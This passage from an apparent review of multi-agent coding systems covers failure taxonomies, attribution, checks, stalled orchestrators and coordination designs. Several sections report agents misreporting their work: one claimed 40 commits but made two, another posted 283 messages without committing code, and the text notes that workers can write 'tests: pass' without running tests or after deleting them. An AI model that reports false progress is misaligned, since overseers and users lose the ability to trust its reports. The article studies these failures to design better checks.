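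| Category | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | 44% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task description (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Checking the result | 24% | Wrong checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

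An earlier version analysed a little over 200 records and gave shares of about 42, 37 and 21%. Some newer papers, including *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), still quote those figures.

The categories are a helpful checklist, but their percentages need careful reading. Repeating finished steps and acting against one's own reasoning make up 29% of the failures, but a single agent can do both, so these failures don't show that having a team was the problem. A run can also have several failures, and the labels don't identify which of them ruined the result. The missing unit in the expense tracker could count as a poor task description, a worker's failure to ask, or an incomplete final check.

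For the same reason, the 24% for checking understates how much a good check could achieve, since such a check could also catch faults from the other two categories. Cemri and colleagues found that many systems run only superficial checks. ChatDev, for example, produced a chess program that compiled but didn't follow the rules of chess. When the researchers added a step that compared the program with the user's overall goal, ChatDev's success rate on a set of small programming tasks rose by 15.6 percentage points. The systems and models in the study are now old, so this gain is a poor guide to what a current team would get.

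*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends the MAST taxonomy to agents that act for different people and keep private information from each other. It notes that the systems used to develop MAST shared an orchestrator and a workspace, which makes MAST the better fit for a coding team working in one repository.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

Knowing the common kinds of failure doesn't tell a builder which agent to fix after a particular run. Researchers call this problem failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's mistake as decisive if replacing it with a correct action would make the failed run succeed, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later steps allowed to adjust. If there are several decisive mistakes, the earliest counts as the cause.

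Under this definition, the orchestrator's plan caused the 1,250.00 if adding the word "cents" to the briefs would have led to a working program. The worker on report.py wrote the line that prints the wrong number, but did so after the orchestrator had made its plan.

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 agent teams in the Who&When dataset. The tasks were general questions, often requiring web research, rather than programming tasks. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the causes, or about 27 minutes per failure. Each was unsure about 15 to 30% of the labels before they discussed them. The researchers then asked language models to find the cause by reading the whole record at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly splitting it in two and choosing the half they thought contained the mistake. The best results were 53.5% for naming the right agent and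 only 14.2% for naming the right step.

Newer methods do much better, at least on their own tests. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 72.3% accuracy in identifying the agent at fault and 50.0% in identifying the step, after removing irrelevant details from the record. *ASCon* (2026), a model trained for this purpose, reached 81.6% and 63.9% on a test that included coding tasks. On code, it beat earlier methods at finding the step by about 11 percentage points. *ASCon*'s results are not directly comparable with the 2025 figures because its main test isn't Who&When.

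Identifying the step that caused a failure remains harder than identifying the agent responsible. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the best step accuracy on both parts of Who&When, yet every method it compared was clearly less accurate at identifying steps than agents. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that asking a general model to find the cause still works badly. A builder could therefore use these tools to decide where to look first, but not to decide automatically which part of a system to change.

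Part of the difficulty is that a failure may not have a single cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) questions whether a failure can always be attributed to one step, and offers a benchmark that keeps each annotator's answer and reasons. Definitions of the failure step also differ. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines it as the step at which failure becomes inevitable. In the expense tracker, that is when the orchestrator accepts the finished program, because after the plan was made, a worker could still have asked about the unit, or the final trial could have exposed the mistake. A definition that selects the plan instead would lead a builder to improve the plan rather than the final check, though the builder may well want to improve both.

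The more reliable method is to rerun the task with the suspected error corrected. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) states this requirement in its title. For the expense tracker, a builder would restore the repository to its state before the workers received their briefs, add the unit to the plan and start the workers again. Model outputs vary between runs, so the builder should also repeat the run without the correction. If the original plan fails all five times and the corrected plan succeeds all five times, the plan is very probably the cause. One success with the corrected plan is weak evidence if the original plan also succeeds in three of its five repeats.

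Such reruns are too expensive to do for every small failure. Without a rerun, Jarmak recommends blaming the earliest failure that the record supports, not the last visible error, and leaving important decisions about causes to a person.

### Where to put the checks

Checks can come before the work, during it, at each merge or at the end. The only direct comparison on a coding team comes from Geng and Neubig, who tried three sets of prompts for CAID on eight libraries from Commit0-Lite while they were developing the system:

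| Instructions | Tests passed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator reviews every worker's code in each round before merging | 60.2% | 3,689 s |
| Workers check their own code | 55.1% | 2,244 s |
| All agents put speed first | 54.0% | 1,909 s |

The pass rate was 5.1 points higher with orchestrator review than with self-checking, but review took 64% longer. Each extra point took about 280 more seconds, similar to the roughly 300 seconds per point added by moving from the speed-first approach to self-checking.

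But the differences could easily be due to chance. On minitorch, one of the eight libraries, two CAID runs differed by 26 points because the orchestrator didn't assign a central file in one of them. An average lead of 5.1 points over eight libraries is 41 points in total, so swings of that size on two libraries could produce the whole lead. The three sets of prompts also differed in more than where the check took place, since the last one included a notice to agents that execution time would count. Geng and Neubig chose self-checking for their main experiments, so CAID's published scores don't include detailed review by the orchestrator.

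The four error routes give better guidance on placement, because each kind of check can see different things:

| Check | What it can stop | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the plan with the user's request, the code and real data | A bad plan, before anyone builds on it | Mistakes that workers make later |
| Worker runs its own tests | Slips within one part | Wrong assumptions in its brief |
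| Harness runs the tests again on the submitted commit | False reports | Faults that no test covers |
| Fresh reviewer reads changes to shared files first | Wrong comments and definitions, before others read them | Problems that appear only when parts run together |
| Trial of the merged program, based on the user's request | Parts that don't fit, and some bad plans | Cases that nobody thought to try |

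For the expense tracker, the most valuable test would load a file from the old version, add a new expense of 12.50 and compare the monthly total with one worked out by hand. Someone other than the workers who wrote the code should write this test, because otherwise the test data may contain the same wrong assumption.

The later a mistake is found, the more work it can take to fix. Correcting the unit in the plan at minute 2 takes one sentence. If the final trial exposes the mistake at minute 30, the team may have to redo all 28 minutes of work after the plan. With the earlier odds, a plan check finds a fault that would have caused this rework in 3% of runs, so it saves an average of 0.84 minutes per run. A check that takes less than 50 seconds would therefore save time on average. The check would be more valuable if the final trial might also miss the mistake, since the user would then get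 a program with wrong totals.

By the same reasoning, models.py warrants careful review and cli.py warrants lighter review, because an error in models.py can reach three other files, while nothing depends on cli.py.

### Why "finished" doesn't mean "correct"

An orchestrator has to decide when a part of the work is done, and many use a test that has little to do with quality. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) distinguishes a coordination contract, which establishes that an agent followed the agreed procedure and declared itself finished, from a verification contract, which would establish that the result is right.

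In one example of a coordination contract, a job counts as complete if the output contains the word "COMPLETE", no tasks are open and the agent has confirmed completion at least twice. A second function accepts any output that contains "tests: pass". A worker can meet all these conditions without running any tests, because they check only what the worker wrote. Asking the worker to confirm a second time adds little, since it has no new information.

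The harness can close this gap by running the tests itself:

```python
def accept(commit):
    result = run_tests(commit)   # run by the harness, in a clean copy
    return result.tests_run > 0 and result.failures == 0
```

This stops false reports about tests, including the case where a worker deleted them all, but it doesn't ensure that the tests are good. Romanchuk and Bondar make the same point about continuous integration, the software that runs a fixed set of checks on every change. It can show that the code builds and passes the existing tests, but not that those tests are sufficient or that the program does what the user meant. For example, if every test in the expense tracker assumes dollars, all of them will pass.

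People are supposed to catch the remaining errors, but they may not have time. If a proper check takes ten minutes, one person can check six changes an hour. Four workers that each submit a change for approval every 20 minutes produce 12 an hour, so the reviewer must either spend half as long on each change or approve half of them unseen. In the week when Groth's project gained 1,516 commits, one person reviewing all of them in 40 hours would have had 95 seconds for each.

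Romanchuk and Bondar describe a "responsibility vacuum", in which someone formally approves each change but nobody both understands it and has the authority to approve it. They argue that adding automated checks makes this worse, because reviewers who see more checks pass look at less code. Their paper is a conceptual argument with schematic examples and no measurements, so the claim about checks is only a plausible guess. Even if it is true, the extra checks may catch more faults than reviewers miss by looking at less code.

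Their remedy is to make people responsible for batches of changes or whole systems instead of individual approvals. In the expense tracker, the user could skip the four separate changes and spend the available time on the list of decisions in the plan, the changes to the shared record type, and one month's report made from real data.

### When the orchestrator stalls

Some failures produce no wrong result because an agent stalls. The orchestrator can give a stalled worker's part to another worker. But if the orchestrator itself stalls, the workers finish their current parts, and then nobody merges their changes or starts the next part. In the expense tracker, if the orchestrator stalled at minute 18, storage.py would be finished but unmerged, report.py would soon be too, and cli.py would never be started.

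An orchestrator can stall if it waits for a command or a worker that never returns, repeats the same steps, or crashes. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a catalogue of 63 incidents with agents in real use, including endless loops, unlimited retries and exhausted budgets. Repeated steps and not recognising when to stop account for 28% of the failures in MAST, although that figure covers all agents, not just orchestrators.

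**Time limits** should be part of the harness, because an agent that is stuck can't be relied on to notice. CAID limits the orchestrator to 50 steps and each worker to 80 in each of two rounds. This ends a loop but not a silent wait, since an orchestrator that is waiting for a frozen command takes no steps. A complete set of limits therefore includes:

- a maximum time for every command and every assignment
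- an alarm if the orchestrator has made no request for several minutes while a finished part is waiting
- an alarm if it keeps making requests but has merged, assigned or rejected nothing for a longer period
- a maximum number of attempts per part, after which the harness asks the user

The last limit also gives a worst case for planning. If storage.py should take 10 minutes, a limit of two attempts of 20 minutes each means the user hears about a problem within 40 minutes.

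**Saved state** lets a new orchestrator take over. CAID saves some of this state, since its main branch contains all merged work and its condensed history keeps the state of the plan. But CAID deletes a worker's worktree when the worker reaches its limit, so uncommitted changes are probably lost. Workers should commit regularly, even when their work isn't ready to merge. In their prompt for PaperBench, Geng and Neubig instruct the orchestrator to treat a missing commit as partial completion and, after reviewing incomplete work, to reassign the task with corrections.

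The harness should write the rest to a file outside the orchestrator's context window after every change:

```json
{
  "request": "Record a currency for every expense and show monthly totals per currency.",
  "decisions": [
    {"rule": "Amounts are whole cents", "evidence": "expenses-2025.csv, row 1"}
  ],
  "tasks": {
    "models":  {"status": "merged", "commit": "a41c"},
    "storage": {"status": "submitted", "commit": "7be2", "attempt": 1},
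    "report":  {"status": "running", "worker": "worker-2", "minutes_left": 9},
    "cli":     {"status": "waiting"}
  }
}
```

**A restart** can then follow a fixed order:

1. The harness stops the old orchestrator, so that two of them can't give orders at once.
2. It compares the file with git. If the file lists storage.py as submitted but the main branch already contains commit 7be2, the old orchestrator stopped between the merge and the update, and the harness corrects the file.
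3. It finds out which workers are still running and leaves them alone if they have time left. Starting a second worker on report.py would waste tokens and could create conflicting versions.
4. It runs the tests on the main branch, in case the old orchestrator merged something faulty just before it stopped.
5. It starts a new orchestrator with the user's request, the file and the test results, but without the old conversation.

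Leaving out the old conversation prevents the new orchestrator from continuing the same loop, but it doesn't remove errors already in the saved file. If the file listed "Amounts are in dollars" as a settled decision, every restart would bring the mistake back, and the new orchestrator would have even less information than the old one about the mistake's source. The file therefore includes evidence next to each decision. The new orchestrator can open row 1 of the old expenses, find 1250 for a purchase that cost 12.50, and correct the unit before it writes another brief.

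## Coordinating through a program or between peers

Time limits and saved state help a team of agents recover when its orchestrator stalls. Developers can also do without a central model by having ordinary software assign the work or by letting the worker agents coordinate among themselves.

### A scheduler that makes no model calls

Bernstein is a tool for running teams of coding agents, and its scheduler is a plain Python program. According to Bernstein's *Why Deterministic Orchestration*, the program repeats a short loop:

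1. It fetches the open tasks and groups them by role, such as backend or testing.
2. For each role that needs more workers, it picks the batch with the highest priority.
3. It starts a new agent with that batch, which contains one to three tasks, in a separate worktree.
4. It checks that running agents still send a regular signal, called a heartbeat. It clears away crashed agents and retries stalled tasks.

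Each agent exits after its batch, so no agent waits for instructions. Other code then checks for evidence that the task is done, such as an existing file or a passing test suite, and returns the task to the queue if the evidence is missing.

Suppose the worker on report.py in the expense tracker crashes at minute 12. The scheduler detects the missing heartbeat and starts a new agent with the same assignment, using no tokens for the decision. It makes the same decision given the same inputs, so a developer can reproduce a wrong assignment in a test and fix it.

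In Bernstein, a model can still turn the user's goal into a task list before the work starts, and other models can review finished code. But the scheduler can't detect an ambiguous task or change the plan when a worker finds a mistake in it. Bernstein's *ADR-006* (2026), the record of this design decision, lists both as drawbacks. A person or an agent can add tasks to the queue at any time, but one of them has to realise that a new task is needed.

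The developer adopted this design after a bad experience with a model as manager. In a competition called rag_challenge, the developer's earlier system had a manager agent named PAPA and 12 workers. They completed more than 737 tasks in about 47 hours, but only about three of the 12 did real work. PAPA repeatedly stopped handing out tasks, leaving the workers idle until a person stepped in. The developer wrote 350 lines of instructions to prevent this, but they didn't work reliably. One worker posted 283 messages without committing any code, and another claimed 40 commits but had made two.

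This is one developer's experience, told in favour of the developer's own tool, and the documentation labels the figures an anecdote with no published data. It also gives the number of tokens needed for coordination as "tens of millions" on one page and "tens of thousands" on another. The larger figure fits better with the developer's estimate that a model manager reads 5,000 to 20,000 tokens per decision. At 10,000 tokens per decision and one decision a minute, the manager would read about 28 million tokens in 47 hours.

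The story also doesn't isolate the effect of the manager, because Bernstein changed the workers too. They now exit after a few tasks, and software checks their claims. The false commit claims could have happened under any manager, and a harness with a time limit could have restarted PAPA. The story is a good reason to put retries and time limits in code, but only weak evidence that a model should never choose the next task.

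### Two requests that meet in the same code

A scheduler needs a complete task list, and sometimes nobody has one. Two developers may each give their own agent a request without knowing about the other's. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ParallACT, a benchmark for this situation with 155 pairs of tasks from 11 open-source repositories. One task in each pair comes from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real programming issues, and the other is a separate request that affects the same code. The researchers built 27 pairs by hand and checked each of the 128 that GPT-5.6 Sol generated.

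In the 85 contradictory pairs, both tasks change the same piece of code, and mechanically combining two correct solutions fails. In one pair, both tasks change a function in Ansible, an automation tool, that checks whether a name is valid. The first task tightens the rules for valid names, and the second adds an option to accept names with dots, such as foo.bar. Although the pair is labelled contradictory, the code can satisfy both requests, but only if it is written to take account of both.

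In the 70 complementary pairs, the two changes have to share an interface. In one pair, the first task makes a program recognise a type of network switch and the second makes it label the software on any switch it has recognised, so neither change is much use without the other.

Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, attempted only 85 of the 155 pairs (50 contradictory and 35 complementary). When agents worked in parallel, Mediratta and colleagues combined their changes in three ways, one of which used a model to resolve conflicts, and counted a success if any of the three combined versions passed. Costs in the table are tokens weighted by price, relative to a single agent that received both tasks.

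| Setup, Claude Opus 4.8 | Contradictory: passed | Cost | Complementary: passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent with both tasks | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| Orchestrator with two workers | 58% | 1.58 | 77% | 1.18 |
| One worker after the other | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| Parallel, told that another agent exists | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
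| Parallel, free messaging through a shared file | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| Parallel, fixed points for exchanging plans through a shared file | 22% | 1.63 | 71% | 1.43 |
| Parallel, fixed points with separate inboxes | 32% | 2.23 | 77% | 1.39 |

The first three setups solved 31, 29 and 27 of the 50 contradictory pairs. These results are too close to rank, since the differences could easily be due to chance. The unaware parallel workers solved only 8, a gap too large to be random.

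Running the workers one after the other used about as many tokens as running them in parallel, so the main drawback of taking turns is the extra time. Per solved contradictory pair, workers using a hand-off needed as many tokens as 2.2 single-agent runs, while unaware parallel workers needed as many as 7.3. With inboxes and fixed exchange points, the figure was still 7.0, because the extra messages used nearly all the tokens that the higher pass rate saved.

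The orchestrator's instructions let it start its two workers together or one after the other. It could therefore have used the sequential hand-off that worked well elsewhere in the table, so its score isn't evidence that the workers could work in parallel.

Giving the parallel workers better tests didn't solve the problem either. When each worker could run the hidden tests for its own task, 98% of the separate changes passed those tests, but only 38% of the combined programs passed both sets of tests. A single agent with all the tests passed both sets 98% of the time.

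Mediratta and colleagues also ran three open-weight models, each in both Claude Code and Codex, on all 155 pairs. These are the averages of the six combinations:

| Setup, open-weight models | Contradictory: passed | Complementary: passed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent with both tasks | 60% | 72% |
| Orchestrator with two workers | 46% | 59% |
| One worker after the other | 60% | 71% |
| Parallel, unaware of each other | 19% | 53% |

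Here the orchestrator did worse than a simple hand-off. This may be partly because its instructions did not allow it to edit any file, even to fix a small problem between the two changes.

The paper also lists the orchestrator with these models at only 66% and 55% of a single agent's cost, which is probably too low. In Codex, the orchestrator's listed cost was 26% to 44% of a single agent's, while two unaware workers cost 92% to 117%. The orchestrator's workers had the same two tasks, so its listed cost probably leaves out some or all of their tokens. The paper doesn't state whether it includes them. The Opus figures look more plausible, because there the orchestrator cost more than two workers without an orchestrator.

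### Why talking helped so little

The agents mostly sent useful messages. In 88% of the contradictory conversations and 76% of the complementary ones, they discussed the code that their tasks had in common. They usually sent messages before their first edit. But agents checked for messages mainly at the start and end of their work, so about a third of messages were never read, and only 21 to 23% reached the other agent before it started editing.

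Agreement often didn't prevent merge conflicts. Of the contradictory runs in which the agents had settled on something concrete, 61% still ended in one. Two agents would agree on a design and then both edit the same function, or each would leave the merging to the other.

Code that didn't meet the requirements caused 92% of single-agent failures. In 58% of parallel agents' contradictory failures, each change passed its own tests but no combination of the changes worked. In 53% of their failures on complementary tasks, the changes merged without trouble but then broke because the two halves used different names, function signatures or forms of data.

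An earlier benchmark, *CooperBench* (2026), reported a "curse of coordination", in which cooperating agents do much worse than a single agent with the same total workload. Its agents had an easier job, since they knew they were teammates and their features were compatible. According to Mediratta and colleagues, these agents still sent vague or badly timed messages, left direct questions unanswered, and broke commitments even after communicating well. ParallACT's agents often tried to keep their commitments but failed. These failures need different remedies. Software can check whether an agent kept a promise about an interface, as AECP's contracts do, but that doesn't help if the promise didn't specify who would write the shared lines.

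In another test, each agent also received the other's task. Opus 4.8 then passed 56% of the contradictory pairs and 83% of the complementary ones, about the same as the orchestrator's 58% and 77%. This suggests that much of an orchestrator's value comes from having both requests in one place, and less from its authority over the workers. Agents who had both tasks named an owner for the disputed code in 85% of the conversations about contradictory pairs. Runs where they named an owner passed 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest.

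However, besides changing the information, the test warned the agents in its prompt that both requirements had to hold after merging, and gave them a command that waits up to 90 seconds for a message. Agents often read messages late, so the command could account for part of the gain. The method also cost 2.74 times as much as a single agent on contradictory tasks. In 15% of the conversations, one agent did both tasks while the other withdrew.

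A team that relies on messages should therefore have the harness deliver them before each edit, instead of leaving agents to check for them. The team should also record one owner for every shared function.

One weakness of taking turns is that the second agent may delete the first one's work. When Mediratta and colleagues let agents see who had changed what, the share of hand-offs in which an agent removed at least half of its predecessor's new lines rose from 15% to 30%, although the researchers had expected less deletion. The transcripts suggest that agents mistook the earlier edits for failed attempts at their own task. A note on what each earlier change was for might prevent this, but the researchers didn't test one.

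### Thousands of requests and one orchestrator

A single agent with both tasks did best, but Mediratta and colleagues argue that collecting all requests in one place is impractical in a large organisation. A central orchestrator would have to gather requests from thousands of people before work could start, which would delay everyone and create a single point of failure. They think taking turns scales no better, because with 100 agents each might have to wait for 99 others.

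This is a serious objection to an orchestrator that reads every request in full. But the experiments used only two agents, so they don't test it. None of the peer arrangements did well enough to be an obvious replacement, either.

The waiting would also usually be much shorter than the example suggests, because only requests that affect the same code need to run in order. If 100 requests formed 50 conflicting pairs, each agent would wait for at most one other. A small program could keep a queue for each shared file and let everything else run in parallel, though this, like Muku's planner, would require identifying each request's files in advance.

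How much this matters depends on how often requests clash, which ParallACT can't show because it includes only pairs that do. Teams without a leader also don't always get such poor results. In Kim and colleagues' study, where all agents worked on one common task, decentralised teams succeeded about as often as centralised ones.

### Text that always converges

Peers can also coordinate without messages, by watching the code change. In *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025), several agents edit one live document, much as people do in an online text editor. The system uses conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs). Every agent's copy of the document labels each insertion with a unique identifier, and a fixed rule uses the identifiers to order insertions made at the same place. Two copies that have received the same edits therefore contain the same text, even if the edits arrived in a different order,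 and no agent has to lock a file or resolve a merge conflict.

One agent first writes an outline of the program, with a TODO marker for each missing part. The workers then claim parts as follows:

1. A worker looks for a part with no owner.
2. It writes its own name next to that part.
3. It waits 50 milliseconds and reads the entry again.
4. If its name is still there, it starts. If another worker's name has replaced it, it looks for a different part.

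When two workers claim the same part, the rule for conflicting entries keeps one name, which eventually appears in every copy. But the workers may not wait long enough before starting. Pugachev reports that a typical update takes 50 milliseconds to reach the other agents and that one in 20 takes more than 200. If a rival's claim is still on its way, both workers could see their own name and start. Elsewhere the paper gives a time below 10 milliseconds, so it is hard to tell how often this would happen. Waiting half a second would reduce the risk and add little delay, since writing the code takes far longer.

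Convergence guarantees that all copies are identical, but the program may still not work. Suppose two agents each add a currency field to the same line of models.py. Git would report a textual conflict, and STORM would reject the second write. A CRDT keeps both insertions, so every agent gets the same file with the field defined twice.

All 600 test runs converged, but some contained semantic conflicts such as duplicate definitions and mismatched types. Pugachev inspected 60 of the runs by hand and estimates that 5 to 10% had such conflicts, so the estimate comes from only about three to six runs. The same passage gives figures of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. These may be each group's share of the conflicts found, since they add up to 100% and are both too high to be conflict rates if the overall rate is 5 to 10%.

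The results for speed were mixed. Pugachev used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to build six web interfaces of under 100 lines each, 50 times in sequence and 50 times with up to five agents in parallel. Parallel work was 21.1% faster for a tic-tac-toe game and 39.4% slower for a program that animates algorithms. Overall, it was 13.1% slower.

Much of the lost time seems to have gone into writing extra code. On the three tasks that slowed down most, the parallel agents wrote 82 to 189% more code than agents working in sequence, the largest increases among the six tasks. Pugachev points out that parallel work was faster per character on five of the six, but that helps little when a user asks for a timer and gets twice as much code. A model rated the parallel programs 25% higher for performance and 7.7% lower for code quality, but no human checked its grades.

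Both modes used the same shared document, so the study doesn't show whether a CRDT works better than worktrees or an orchestrator. The programs were also so small that there was little work to divide among agents.

### Sixteen agents and one compiler

Larger projects give a better idea of how much agents can build by coordinating through shared state, though they lack controlled comparisons. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Carlini describes 16 agents that wrote a compiler without an orchestrator. In nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 produced about 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux kernel for three types of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

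The agents coordinated through git. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file named after it, such as parse_if_statement.txt, to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git accepted only one claim, and the other agent had to choose another task. Each agent worked in its own copy of the code, merged the others' changes, uploaded the result and deleted its claim. Conflicts were frequent, but the agents resolved them.

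This worked while there were hundreds of failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which amounted to one huge test. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve the files compiled with the agents' compiler. Agents with different selections of files found different bugs and could work in parallel again. Later they also had to look for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

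The team had no orchestrator, but Carlini did part of an orchestrator's job by dividing the kernel problem, designing the tests, and giving some agents special roles such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini added stricter automatic checks on every change.

The compiler's output was also slow, and it still relied on GCC for one step of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Willison (2026) reported in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. The project shows that 16 equal agents can build something substantial when good tests divide the work. There was no second run under an orchestrator, so it can't show which arrangement would have been cheaper or better.

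### How Cursor gave up on equal agents

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, also began with agents of equal status. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes how the agents chose their own tasks and recorded them in one shared file, which they had to lock before changing. They held the lock too long, failed to release it, or changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three.

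Cursor then dropped the locks and made writes fail if the file had changed since the agent read it. This was more robust, but the agents now avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the large problems.

Carlini's agents had a separate claim file for each task, so claiming one task didn't block the others. They also had a test suite that showed what to do next. These differences may explain why peer agents got further on the compiler than in Cursor's early experiments, although Carlini also used a newer model.

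Central control didn't work straight away at Cursor either. Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes the designs that followed:

| Design | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| A planner writes the plan, a lead agent assigns it to workers, and a judge decides whether to go again | The slowest worker held everyone up, and the plan couldn't change until the next cycle |
| One lead agent plans, assigns, reviews and merges without a break | It paused at random, did the workers' jobs itself and declared the work finished too early |
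| Planners hand parts of their area to sub-planners, and workers only carry out tasks | Planners sometimes duplicated or undid each other's decisions |

The second design failed in much the same way as PAPA. Cursor blamed the number of jobs the lead agent had, which included exploring, planning, editing, merging and judging. It then divided planning among several models, whereas Bernstein moved the scheduling into code. Both changes leave each model with less to keep track of.

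Cursor also removed an agent that checked and merged all changes, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. It stopped requiring every commit to be free of errors, because one typo could stop the whole system while many agents rushed to fix it. Cursor now accepts a small, steady number of faults and recommends a final clean-up on a separate branch before release. This makes sense with hundreds of workers and a person who waits days for the result, but in the expense tracker, where cli.py builds directly on models.py, an unrepaired fault would soon reach the next worker.

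*Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, July 2026) reports a test in which the old and new versions of Cursor's system each had to write SQLite, a widely used database, from its 835-page manual. In the new version, the planners make design decisions themselves and record them in shared documents. Cursor also brought back a merging agent, a neutral one that merges changes only when two workers' changes conflict.

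After four hours, the new version passed 73 to 85% of a hidden test suite, depending on the models, while the old one passed 11 to 77%. With Grok 4.5, the old version produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts in less than two hours, before Cursor stopped it. The new one produced fewer than 1,000 in four hours. The old run also produced three separate packages for handling SQL, the database's query language, because planners had solved the same problem independently.

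The July test compares two systems that both have planners and workers, so it doesn't show that planners work better than equal agents. Cursor also changed many things at once, including the version-control software and the way agents review code, and it was testing its own product. The evidence for abandoning equal agents is Lin's description of the early trials, which included no measured comparison. The conflict counts do show that planners alone don't prevent conflicts if nothing stops two of them from deciding the same question.

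Dividing the roles also made it possible to use a cheaper model for the workers. With GPT-5.5 in every role, the SQLite project cost $10,565. With Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker, it cost $1,339, of which $411 was for the workers. On Codex, by contrast, cheaper workers lowered the team's scores. Cursor's planners may have written more precise assignments, which could explain the difference, but the tasks and models differed too.

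### Which arrangement fits which job

The choice depends mainly on who knows about all the requests, and on whether the work is already divided.

| Arrangement | Conditions that favour it | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Model as orchestrator | One user, an unclear request, and a plan that will probably change | Tokens for coordination, and decisions that are hard to reproduce |
| Program as scheduler | Many clearly described tasks, long unattended runs, a fixed budget | The ability to notice an ambiguous task or a wrong plan |
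| One worker after the other | A few requests that change the same code | Time |
| Peers with messages | Separate requests that need a common interface but few common lines | Reliability, and tokens for messages that may arrive too late |
| Equal agents with shared state | Hundreds of independent tasks and tests that can prove each one wrong | Someone responsible for problems that no single task covers |
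| Several planners with workers | A project too large for one orchestrator's context window | Simplicity, since the planners need coordinating too |

Bernstein's *Deterministic vs. LLM-Based Orchestration* suggests using a model as the manager for fewer than about 20 tasks and four agents, and a program for more. These limits are the developer's rule of thumb and aren't based on measurements. Clear task descriptions are probably a better guide than the number of tasks, because a program can run 300 well-defined tasks as easily as three.

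The arrangements also combine well. In the expense tracker, a model could write the plan and the briefs, and a program could then start workers, enforce time limits and run the tests. The program would call the model again only if a worker reported that the plan was wrong. If a second developer asks for a new "receipt number" field, the program should hold that request until the currency change is merged, because both change models.py. A request for a new colour scheme can start at once because it touches none of the four files.
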